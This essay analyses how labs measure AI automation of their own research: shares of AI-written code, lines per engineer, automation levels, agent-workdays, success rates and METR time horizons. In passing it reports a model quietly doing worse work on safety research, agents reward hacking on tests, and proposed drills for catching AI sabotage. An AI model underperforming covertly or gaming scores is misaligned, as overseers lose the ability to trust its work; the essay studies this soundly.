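Meta set targets for its engineers that use two further definitions. According to internal documents that Jacobs describes, the company wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in late 2025. For the first half of 2026, it wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. A team could meet the second target with AI writing about half of its code, rather than three-quarters. If 65% of engineers only just met the 75% threshold, the others used no AI, and everybody wrote the same amount, AI's share would be 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%.

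Figures from elsewhere in the industry vary too much to rank usefully. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. The financial company Chime reported that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. TechSpot, which collected about a dozen such figures, warns that some describe new code, others shipped code, and others work that AI only assisted.

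OpenAI's reports on its own research emphasize the amount of code more than AI's share of it. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its researchers were contributing code faster, and its November report lists "Lines of code changed" as one of three measures of output, alongside experiments and a capabilities index. The closest thing to a share in the press coverage comes from an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon and said in January that AI wrote 100% of his code. That is credible for one person, but it isn't strong evidence about the whole company, where other people may work differently.

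### Why the share matters less near 100%

A percentage can't go above 100, while the amount of code can keep growing. Suppose that a lab's people go on typing the same number of lines, *H*, and agents add more and more. If AI's share is *s*, people's lines make up the remaining 1 − *s*, so

total lines = *H* / (1 − *s*)

At a share of 50%, the lab produces 2*H* lines, twice what its people type. At 80% it produces 5*H*, at 90% 10*H*, and at 99% 100*H*. Going from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the total, as does going from 0% to 50% or from 98% to 99%.

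AI's share can rise by the same amount even if the lab's output of code doesn't grow. If the lab keeps merging 100,000 lines a month but its people type 10,000 of them instead of 20,000, AI's share again goes from 80% to 90%, because agents have taken over some of the typing. The percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need the line counts to distinguish them.

The share alone could not settle a disagreement that followed Redwood Research's check. Redwood guessed that even a true share of 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader objected in the comments that this would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a long way, and expected a gain of at least fourfold. The objection works if engineers type about as much code as before, since the total would then be ten times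 as large and most of the new lines would have to be nearly worthless. But if engineers have mostly stopped typing code, the total might only have doubled, and productivity could have less than doubled even if the code is good.

Small errors in attribution also matter more when the reported AI share is high. If a lab reports a share of 95%, its total is 20 times what people write, assuming the amount they type stays constant. But if three of the remaining five percentage points are auto-generated code, or agents' lines that the records missed, people wrote only 2% and the total is 50 times their output.

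Claude Code may already have reached this range. The figure for that product was about 90% in both January and October 2026. Because the figures are rounded, the share could have moved by a few points, but anyone who followed only the share would conclude that little had changed in those nine months.

### Eight times as much code per engineer

Anthropic also publishes the amount of code, which has no ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Lines per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. (The introduction to the same report gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which would include part of the rise. The comparison with 2024 is the more precise one.)

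Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. It says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. This removes one reason to pad code, but engineers using AI agents may still produce too much of it.

The volume of code then grew much faster than Claude's share of it. According to 金融界, the amended S-1 puts the daily volume per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average, up from eight times in the second quarter. Over roughly the same period, Claude's published share rose from over 80% to over 90%.

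The growth in merged code and Claude's share of it can be checked against each other. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost none of them from Claude, would merge 800 at eight times that rate. If Claude wrote just over 80% of those, up to 160 came from other sources. That is more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024, even though some staff say they have stopped writing code. The most likely explanation, given in Anthropic's footnote, is that many of the remaining lines are auto-generated or were written by Claude but not recorded as such. At 45 times the 2024 rate, the engineer would merge 4,500 lines a day. If 100 of them still came from sources other than Claude, Claude's share would be about 98%. The reported "over 90%" is consistent with that share but too imprecise to confirm it. These calculations assume that Anthropic counted the same way in both quarters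 and that the typical engineer is close to the average one.

A fivefold rise in a single quarter also casts doubt on whether lines of code track useful work. Engineers may well have run many more agents at once over the summer, but it is hard to believe that each engineer got five times as much useful work done. METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate researchers' speed-up from the eightfold figure, but he had to assume that code written in 2026 is as good and as concise as code from before 2025.

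Counting lines can overstate how much work AI does. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose assessment Nolan cites, finds that models over-complicate code and leave behind code that no longer does anything. If an agent takes 120 lines to solve a problem that a person would solve in 40, a line count records three times the output. The count can also miss good work, since an engineer who deletes 500 redundant lines improves the codebase but adds nothing to a tally of new lines. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though opinion inside the company was divided. Even if the code is now correct and readable, it may still be longer than necessary.

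Some kinds of work also generate far more lines than others. Jacobs lists refactoring and migration among the main uses of AI at Google. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, and migration moves it to a new system. Both can involve making nearly the same change to thousands of lines. Agents are well suited to such jobs, and as a company gives them more of this work, its line count will rise faster than the difficulty of what they do.

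The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how useful the tools are when managers are trying to raise it. Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and Meta has percentage targets. An engineer who has to show a high share can let an agent write code they could have typed just as quickly. Redwood points out that even without formal targets, an AI company's staff may use its models as much as possible to learn what they can do.

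OpenAI's count of lines of code raises the same doubts. Grendel1209, writing on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026), took the chart in OpenAI's November report to show roughly an eightfold rise in lines per contributor, but doubted that this corresponded cleanly to productivity. Grendel1209 also noticed that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, one sign that more code need not mean faster progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that people OpenAI interviewed for the study complained about "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. OpenAI had written in September that the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Its count of agent-workdays, which adds up agents' running time, similarly records activity.

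Counting lines still has some use. The count doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and a company that applies one definition for years can show when its way of working changed. The bends in Anthropic's curve in 2025 and 2026 are informative for that reason, regardless of how valuable each line is. Despite its objections, Redwood thought AI's share of merged lines might be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than a speed-up.

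Epoch AI has tried to measure code by estimated effort instead of lines. It took 7,524 changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex and had three models from different companies estimate how many hours of human work each change represented. The models received each change's title and description, the number of lines in each file, the notes that came with the edits, and a sample of the altered code. Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates and divided the hours evenly among the people and days involved. It left out six changes that brought in code from elsewhere or code it had already counted, since a model given one change at a time would count them as new work.

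This method should count an edit that renames something in 5,000 places as a few minutes of work. But the models' input includes line counts, so their estimates may still be higher for a long-winded change than for a short one that does the same job. As with Claude's 800 fixes, the estimated hours also may not be labour that anyone saved.

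## Measuring how much of the research work AI does

A perfect count of code would still measure only part of AI R&D. Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, which includes writing code, managing infrastructure and supervising training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Suppose a researcher thinks of an experiment, works out how to run it and interprets the results, while an agent writes all the code. AI's share of the code is 100%, but few people would say that AI did all the research. Measuring AI's share of the other work first requires a list of the tasks involved.

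### Epoch AI's list of tasks

O\*NET, the American catalogue of jobs, is little help in measuring AI's share of research work. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 listed tasks. The first, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, describes nearly all the work at a lab. Epoch AI therefore published its own list of tasks in June 2026, based on earlier research and brainstorming.

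Epoch AI's list has six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), each split into subcategories and then into tasks. The "run" phase, for example, has subcategories for watching training and test runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI divided a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It tried to be especially specific about tasks that need research judgement (skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing), such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. People disagree about how soon AI will make these choices well, so a list that included them only as parts of larger tasks would be of little use.

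Epoch AI calls this a first attempt, and the list describes research as people do it today. Agents may not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, if they can pass on results in another way. AI systems might also make progress in ways completely different from how labs work today, and the list would miss that progress.

### The six automation levels

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The table summarizes its definitions of the ratings, with an invented example in which a researcher needs to know why the loss in a training run suddenly jumped.

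| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher reads the logs and finds the cause alone |
| AL1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how the work is done | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script to plot the measurements; the researcher chooses the measurements and checks the script |
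| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent tests three causes that the researcher suspects; the researcher decides which explanation holds |
| AL4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for the cause and a fix; the agent finds both after one correction, and the researcher approves the fix |
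| AL5: autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the jump, repairs the run and restarts it without anyone asking |

Grading most public claims means choosing between AL3 and AL4, which depends largely on who breaks the problem into parts. The case of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic seems to be AL4, since Claude chose the method. MiniMax's research routine is harder to grade. A researcher brings the idea and discusses it with the agent, which suggests AL3 for the experiment as a whole. But launching the run and reading its logs might well reach AL4 if graded as separate tasks. So the same work can get different grades depending on how finely the grader divides it.

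The levels describe who did the work, not how well, so an agent can be rated as leading a task that it does badly. They are also ranks with no fixed distance between them, so an average of 3.2 is hard to interpret. For example, moving a task from AL1 to AL2 may save an hour a week, while moving it from AL4 to AL5 may leave nobody who understands it. Anthropic published the share of work at or above a given level, which is clearer.

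### Claude's share of AI R&D at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. It will publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the finest categories, averaging about 40 sampled tasks each. The tree is several times as detailed as Epoch AI's list. Claude then investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model judged the automation level.

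In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, and over 90% was at AL3 or higher. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. By subtraction, roughly 65% was at exactly AL3 and less than 10% was below it. At Anthropic, then, an agent usually did large pieces of a task under close human direction. Headlines about Claude leading a quarter of the work are accurate but omit this more common arrangement.

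It is also easy to misread the 26% as the amount of work that Claude did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude does 80% of the labour in work at AL4, 50% at AL3 and 20% below that. With 26%, 65% and 9% of the work in those three groups, its total would be

0.26 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55

Claude would then do over half of the labour while leading only a quarter of the work. The assumed percentages are guesses, and different ones would change the totals.

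The growth since February is more striking than the level. IT之家 reports that the figure started at under 1%, though its wording could refer either to the work that Claude leads or to all work at AL3 and above. It must mean the work that Claude leads, because Anthropic had said in January that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, and it is hard to see how that could happen with less than 1% of the work at AL3 or above.

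A rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months is very fast, but part of the speed may come from the scale itself. Many categories could have been just short of AL4 in February, so a moderate improvement in the model could have moved them all past the threshold at about the same time. A measure with thresholds tends to move in jumps, and it can also stay flat while the work is still changing. The task list is also a complication because it comes from July's records. If Anthropic graded February against the same list, the comparison shows how the company did July's kinds of work in February, when its staff may have been doing a different mix of work.

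The records probably overstate AI's share of the work. An agent's session leaves a complete log, while an hour that a researcher spends thinking about which project to drop may leave one line in Slack or nothing. Work of that kind is the least automated, so a sample of documents is likely to contain too little of it. Claude also served as both investigator and judge, and if it tends to overrate what an agent contributed, a second copy may well do the same. Epoch AI called even its own ratings "quite subjective". The obvious test is to have researchers grade a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades, and then publish how often the two agree.

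The total also depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day on coding and four on planning. Agents then take over the coding at AL4 and need half an hour of supervision a day, so the researcher now plans for seven and a half hours. Each day, the agents finish 90 small coding tasks and the researcher makes ten planning decisions.

| Weight given to each kind of work | Share at AL4 |
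|---|---|
| Equal weight for coding and planning | 50% |
| Number of tasks completed | 90% |
| Researcher's hours, before the agents | 50% |
| Researcher's hours, with the agents | 6% |

All four rows describe the same day. Counting completed tasks inflates the agents' share if they split their work into small pieces. Counting the researcher's current hours understates it, because work that agents do well takes up almost none of those hours. But the hours show where people are still needed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Current hours are the better measure of how close a lab is to running without people, and fixed weights are probably better for measuring how much the work has changed since last year.

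By its own count, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time. This figure measures activity and is little help in estimating AI's share of the research. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and have them monitor figures like this one. It also expects the figures to change if labs coordinate to slow development.

### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has mainly measured how much its researchers use agents. Its best-known figure is the number of agent-workdays per human workday, where an agent-workday is one coding agent running for eight hours, whatever it produces. For OpenAI's research organisation, the ratio was below one before June 2026 and had reached 3.1 by mid-August. OpenAI reported a ratio of 5.7 in November, an increase of 84% in about three months.

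eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Running time is an input, like the hours on a timesheet, and the arithmetic takes no account of results. Suppose a researcher starts four agents at nine in the morning and leaves them running for eight hours:

4 agents × 8 hours = 32 agent-hours
32 agent-hours ÷ 8 hours per workday = 4.0 agent-workdays

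The number of agent-workdays depends on how long agents run, regardless of whether they succeed at their tasks, which OpenAI also tracks. A researcher who runs four agents for a day scores 4.0, even if one repeats a test that can't pass, another analyses the wrong dataset, a third writes a feature that the team rejects, and the last gets stuck in an installation. A colleague who runs a single agent for two hours scores 0.25, even if it finds the fault that has held up the whole team for a week.

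The score can fall when agents improve. If a new model finishes the same jobs in half the time and researchers give it no extra work, a score of 3.1 falls to 1.55. But people have found more for the agents to do, which is presumably why the score keeps rising.

Converting the ratio into a share gives 76% (3.1 agent-workdays out of a total of 4.1) or 85% (5.7 out of 6.7). These percentages look like the ones for code, but they don't establish that AI does 85% of OpenAI's research, because the calculation treats an hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of a researcher's work, which nobody has shown.

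Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, make the count harder to interpret. eWeek, citing another publication, reports that the 3.1 figure includes them, but OpenAI itself says this only about its figures for how many agents each person runs at once. If the ratio includes subagents, a single request that runs ten of them for an hour counts as eleven agent-hours, including the hour of the agent that started them. The ratio could then rise because the software divided tasks differently, even if researchers' requests stayed the same. OpenAI's data also cover most but not all use of agents, so the true running time is probably somewhat higher.

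OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay by the company's finance chief, has since used the figure without these qualifications to support the argument that better models make more work worth doing. That may be true, but the figure can't show it, because the measure scores four agents at 4.0 even if all four fail.

Spending gives some idea of who uses the agents. By mid-August the median researcher, the one in the middle of the ranking by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day. At the 90th percentile the figure was above $7,000, nearly twelve times as much. Everyone in the top tenth spent at least $7,000, and the next 40% at least $600, so the average must have been at least

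0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

The average is therefore more than 1.5 times the median, and probably much higher. Running time may be just as uneven. A team of ten would also average 3.1 agents per person if nine people each kept one agent busy all day and the tenth kept 22 busy. "Researcher" here also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI values this use at API prices, which outside customers pay for access to its models. Its own costs may be quite different. A price cut would lower the reported spending even if everyone worked as before, and a switch to a more expensive model would raise it.

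To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, into Epoch AI's categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. Every category grew between January and August, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean less use. Token counts are a poor measure of importance. An agent monitoring a training run reads thousands of lines and may write only one sentence, while an agent converting old code to a new format writes a lot. If most of the counted text is written by agents, the breakdown will understate monitoring.

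OpenAI's most persuasive figure may be the number of new technical support requests that researchers post each day in one of the company's main internal help channels. That number fell in 2026, and as far as OpenAI knows, the requests did not move to another channel where people answer. Running more agents does not in itself lower the number, because it counts requests made by people. Better documentation or more reliable systems could also have reduced the requests, but together with the falling attendance at office hours, the drop is good evidence that agents have taken over a job that colleagues used to do. The figure covers only one fairly small kind of work.

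### Fourteen proposed metrics

At the start of 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that the evidence on the automation of AI R&D came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to fill the gaps. They chose the metrics to be used together, since none tracks automation perfectly. The table compares their proposals with what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. "No" means that the metric is not in the two companies' September 2026 reports.

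| Metric | What it measures | Do the labs report it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI R&D tests | AI's scores on tasks such as reproducing research papers | Yes, mainly when they release models |
| 2. Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Only isolated comparisons |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | Only related tests |
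| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency towards sabotage, cheating on scores and similar behaviour | Yes, mainly when they release models |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | No, but both publish pretraining loss |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and productivity gains | In part; Anthropic has studied its engineers |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as research priorities and releases | Only general statements that people decide |
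| 8. Researchers' time | How people divide their hours among activities | No |
| 9. Defects | Share of AI's output with faults, by level of oversight | No |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | In part, through incident reports and monitoring figures |
| 11. Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance | No |
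| 12. Use of computing | How computing power is divided among activities | In part |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | No |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | No |

The labs tend to report how well their models perform and how much people use them, but they say less about how their staffing has changed. The reason is more likely to be commercial secrecy than difficulty alone, because Chan and colleagues consider headcount and capital share relatively straightforward for a company to track. For some metrics, including capital share and the use of computing, they suggest that companies report in confidence to governments, which could then publish industry totals.

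Headcount and capital share are easy to measure but also easy to misinterpret. A falling headcount could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers, but a lab that automates quickly and has plenty of money may hire more of them. Capital share can rise without any automation. If a lab spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on people, its capital share is 90%. If it then raises its computing spending to $19 billion to build a much larger model, the share rises to 95%, even if researchers haven't handed any tasks to agents.

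How a company divides its computing power could distinguish these cases, since automation should shift computing towards running models inside the company. Anthropic has published a snapshot for one week in July, but according to IT之家 it mainly divides computing between AI R&D and safety research. OpenAI's September report breaks down the computing it assigned to reinforcement learning by class of model. Neither breakdown shows how much computing the companies' own agents use.

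Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish pretraining loss curves. The curve that Kaplan released in December 2026 shows how far loss has fallen over time. Loss can fall because researchers found better methods or because the company used more computing power, and the efficiency metric is meant to separate these two causes.

The most useful missing data is probably on how researchers spend their time. OpenAI breaks down what its agents write by type of work, but has no matching chart of how its staff spend their days. Such a chart would supply the weights for Anthropic's automation levels and show which tasks still take up human time. It could also show whether researchers use the hours they save to check the agents' work or to start more projects. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this data with automatic time-tracking software, but a company would have to watch its staff closely,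 and they list privacy among the problems to solve.

Some metrics would be more alarming together than separately. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned, for example, if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while the share of faulty AI output also rose. A lab that published only the first measure could present the growth as a sign of success.

### How an average can hide an AI-led project

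Two labs could both report that AI leads 10% of the work even if that work is spread differently across their projects. For example, each lab might have ten research projects of the same size. In the first lab, every project has 10% of its tasks at AL4 and the rest at AL3. In the second, nine projects are entirely at AL3 and one is entirely at AL4.

People in the first lab closely direct nine-tenths of every project, so they have a fair chance of noticing if one goes wrong. In one of the second lab's projects, nobody directs any step closely. Agents design, run and interpret the experiments, and a person approves the results. If that project is about better ways of training models, its importance is far greater than its one-tenth share of the total.

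Sorting work by type of task makes a fully autonomous project harder to find. A category like "analyse experimental results" combines every team's work, and its grade reflects what is typical. A project could run at AL5 from start to finish without changing any category's grade if it contributed only 1% of the tasks in each category it involved. If Anthropic assigned one grade to each category, its statement that none of the measured work was fully autonomous doesn't rule out such a project.

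Anthropic has described an AI safety project with nine agents in which people did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. Spread across 378 categories of task, the project's 800 agent-hours would barely affect the average at a company running tens of thousands of agents. To show such cases, a lab would have to grade whole projects as well as types of task, and publish the grades of its most automated projects next to the average.

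## Testing how well AI does the work

Automation levels measure who did the work and agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran, but neither measures the quality of the results. To assess quality, a lab can check the tasks its researchers actually give to agents, or set its own tasks and score the answers. The researchers' tasks are the ones that matter, but the mix changes from month to month. A lab can keep its own tasks the same, though most of them have a clear right answer, which much research lacks.

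### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI checks real tasks by having an AI agent examine researchers' work with their coding agents and judge whether each task succeeded. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises the company's November report, agents succeeded without human intervention on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

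Success without intervention is a strict standard. In OpenAI's September count, more than half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour group needed some help. If that ratio held in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they completed over 26% with or without help. The unaided rate matters most to a researcher who wants to leave an agent running overnight, while the total matters most to one who is available to help. Neither rate reflects how much help the agents needed, since a one-line reply and an hour of debugging both count as interventions.

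Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) misreads the second figure in a TechRadar article, reporting that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That 75% should include tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in.

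The 79% is hard to interpret because most checks on a healthy training run find nothing. If 80 out of 100 checks have no fault to find, an agent that always reports no fault would be right 80% of the time and miss every fault. A lab that relies on agents to watch expensive runs needs to know what share of real faults they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

The classifier also can't judge tasks that leave too little evidence of their outcome, and OpenAI's September figures leave out these uncertain tasks. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Work with automatic checks is more likely to have a clear outcome than, say, an analysis of why one model writes better than another, so such a rate probably describes coding better than analysis.

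Some mistakes also surface only after the task seems complete. In October, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, but a subtle fault in an experiment may go unnoticed for months after a classifier has recorded a success.

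The researchers OpenAI interviewed were less satisfied than the rising rates might suggest. They criticised the agents' "AI slop" and research judgement. An agent can complete a task as requested and still produce code that is hard for the next person to change, or an analysis nobody needed. Low success also doesn't necessarily mean low ability, since OpenAI found in November that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

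### What researchers choose to delegate

Researchers give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well. This creates a selection problem, because the success rate depends on both the model and the researchers' choice of tasks, and either can change without the other.

Suppose researchers delegate both routine and hard tasks, each of which would take a person about three hours. The numbers in the table are invented, but the first two rows reproduce OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46%.

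| Situation | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Routine share of delegated tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 10% | 22% | 23% |
| Same model, better choice of tasks | 70% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Better model, more ambitious choice | 85% | 30% | 20% | 41% |

In the second row, the overall rate doubles although the model hasn't changed. In the third row, a new model is better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate falls from 46% to 41% because researchers now trust it with harder work.

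Learning which tasks to delegate to a model can make a large difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learned to recognise the tasks it always completes could delegate only those and raise the success rate from about half to nearly 100%.

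A large part of the rise is probably real, although OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, and it also updated its method for the November comparison. Success rose in both time bands despite two changes that should have lowered it. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. They have also been giving agents far more to do, and the tasks people hand over last are usually the ones they trust agents with least.

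OpenAI could separate the two causes by running new models on a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, or by publishing a rate in which each type of task keeps the same weight from month to month. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and assigning the models at random.

### METR's set tasks

The best-known results on set tasks are METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

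METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 64-hour tasks. A long 50% horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failure on much shorter work.

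METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

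The measurements became unreliable as models became too capable for the tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error. In April, Lee suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the larger set.

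Suppose 20 tasks each need ten hours of human work. Under the formula, with *b* still at 1, a model with a 50-hour horizon should fail about three of them, and a model with a 200-hour horizon about one. Two broken tasks or two lucky runs could therefore account for a fourfold difference in the estimated horizon. METR needs longer tasks to tell such models apart, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. METR also has to check successful runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

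METR's November 2026 update to the test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. Models remain weaker where success is harder to define.

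In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Calling none of the designs useful is probably too harsh for a borderline result, and the graded scale shows progress that a yes-or-no judgment would hide. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

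A few days earlier, METR (2026) had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested before release. METR found the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. It based the first finding mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong results in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task modeled on a public race to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version.

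Success on set tasks doesn't reliably predict success at a lab's daily work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Part of the gap may come from how the two organisations estimate the time a human needs. METR's testers start with little background, like new hires, so a task that takes them two hours might take someone who already knows the code 30 minutes. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee, its two-hour tasks are harder than METR's, and the same model would score lower on them.

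METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a researcher's request may depend on what was said in last week's meeting. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how readers interpret the chart, which people often share online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A test made up mostly of self-contained software tasks can't support that claim. It is better evidence about the parts of AI R&D that resemble those tasks, such as fixing a program or making training code faster.

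### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

To get closer to ordinary work, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

The average scores were nevertheless fairly high, at 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages measure how close the work came to the standard, so 82% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 completed 82% of the tasks acceptably. A report that is mostly right can still be unusable if its main finding is wrong. It can also be a good draft that saves an employee a day, a benefit that pass-or-fail grading wouldn't capture.

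The two models differed by 17 points even though they were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Models with similar general scores can evidently differ a good deal in how useful they are for a particular job, so a lab that picks its coding agent from benchmark scores may pick the wrong one.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters beyond Epoch AI, because labs use models to grade research and measure automation. OpenAI's classifier is an AI agent, and Anthropic used Claude to grade how much of its research Claude leads. If models overrate work that resembles their own, such figures will be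 too high.

Of these tests, human grading against a real standard probably comes closest to measuring what an employer wants to know. But it is slow, and it covers only one small organisation, whose staff study AI progress and don't train large models. The results apply more to analysis and writing than to the engineering that takes up much of a lab's time.

### Research judgement

Choosing what to work on is harder to test than doing the work, partly because a lab seldom learns how the ideas it rejected would have turned out. One solution is to compare a model's choices with those of experts, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did in *TASTE* using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

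A score of 60% on only 92 pairs, or about 55 correct answers, is close to what luck can produce. Someone who guessed every time would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and if five models all guessed, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one of them would. The human score of 77%, or about 71 pairs, is far too high to put down to luck. It also shows that informed people often disagree about which proposal is better, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model to score 100%.

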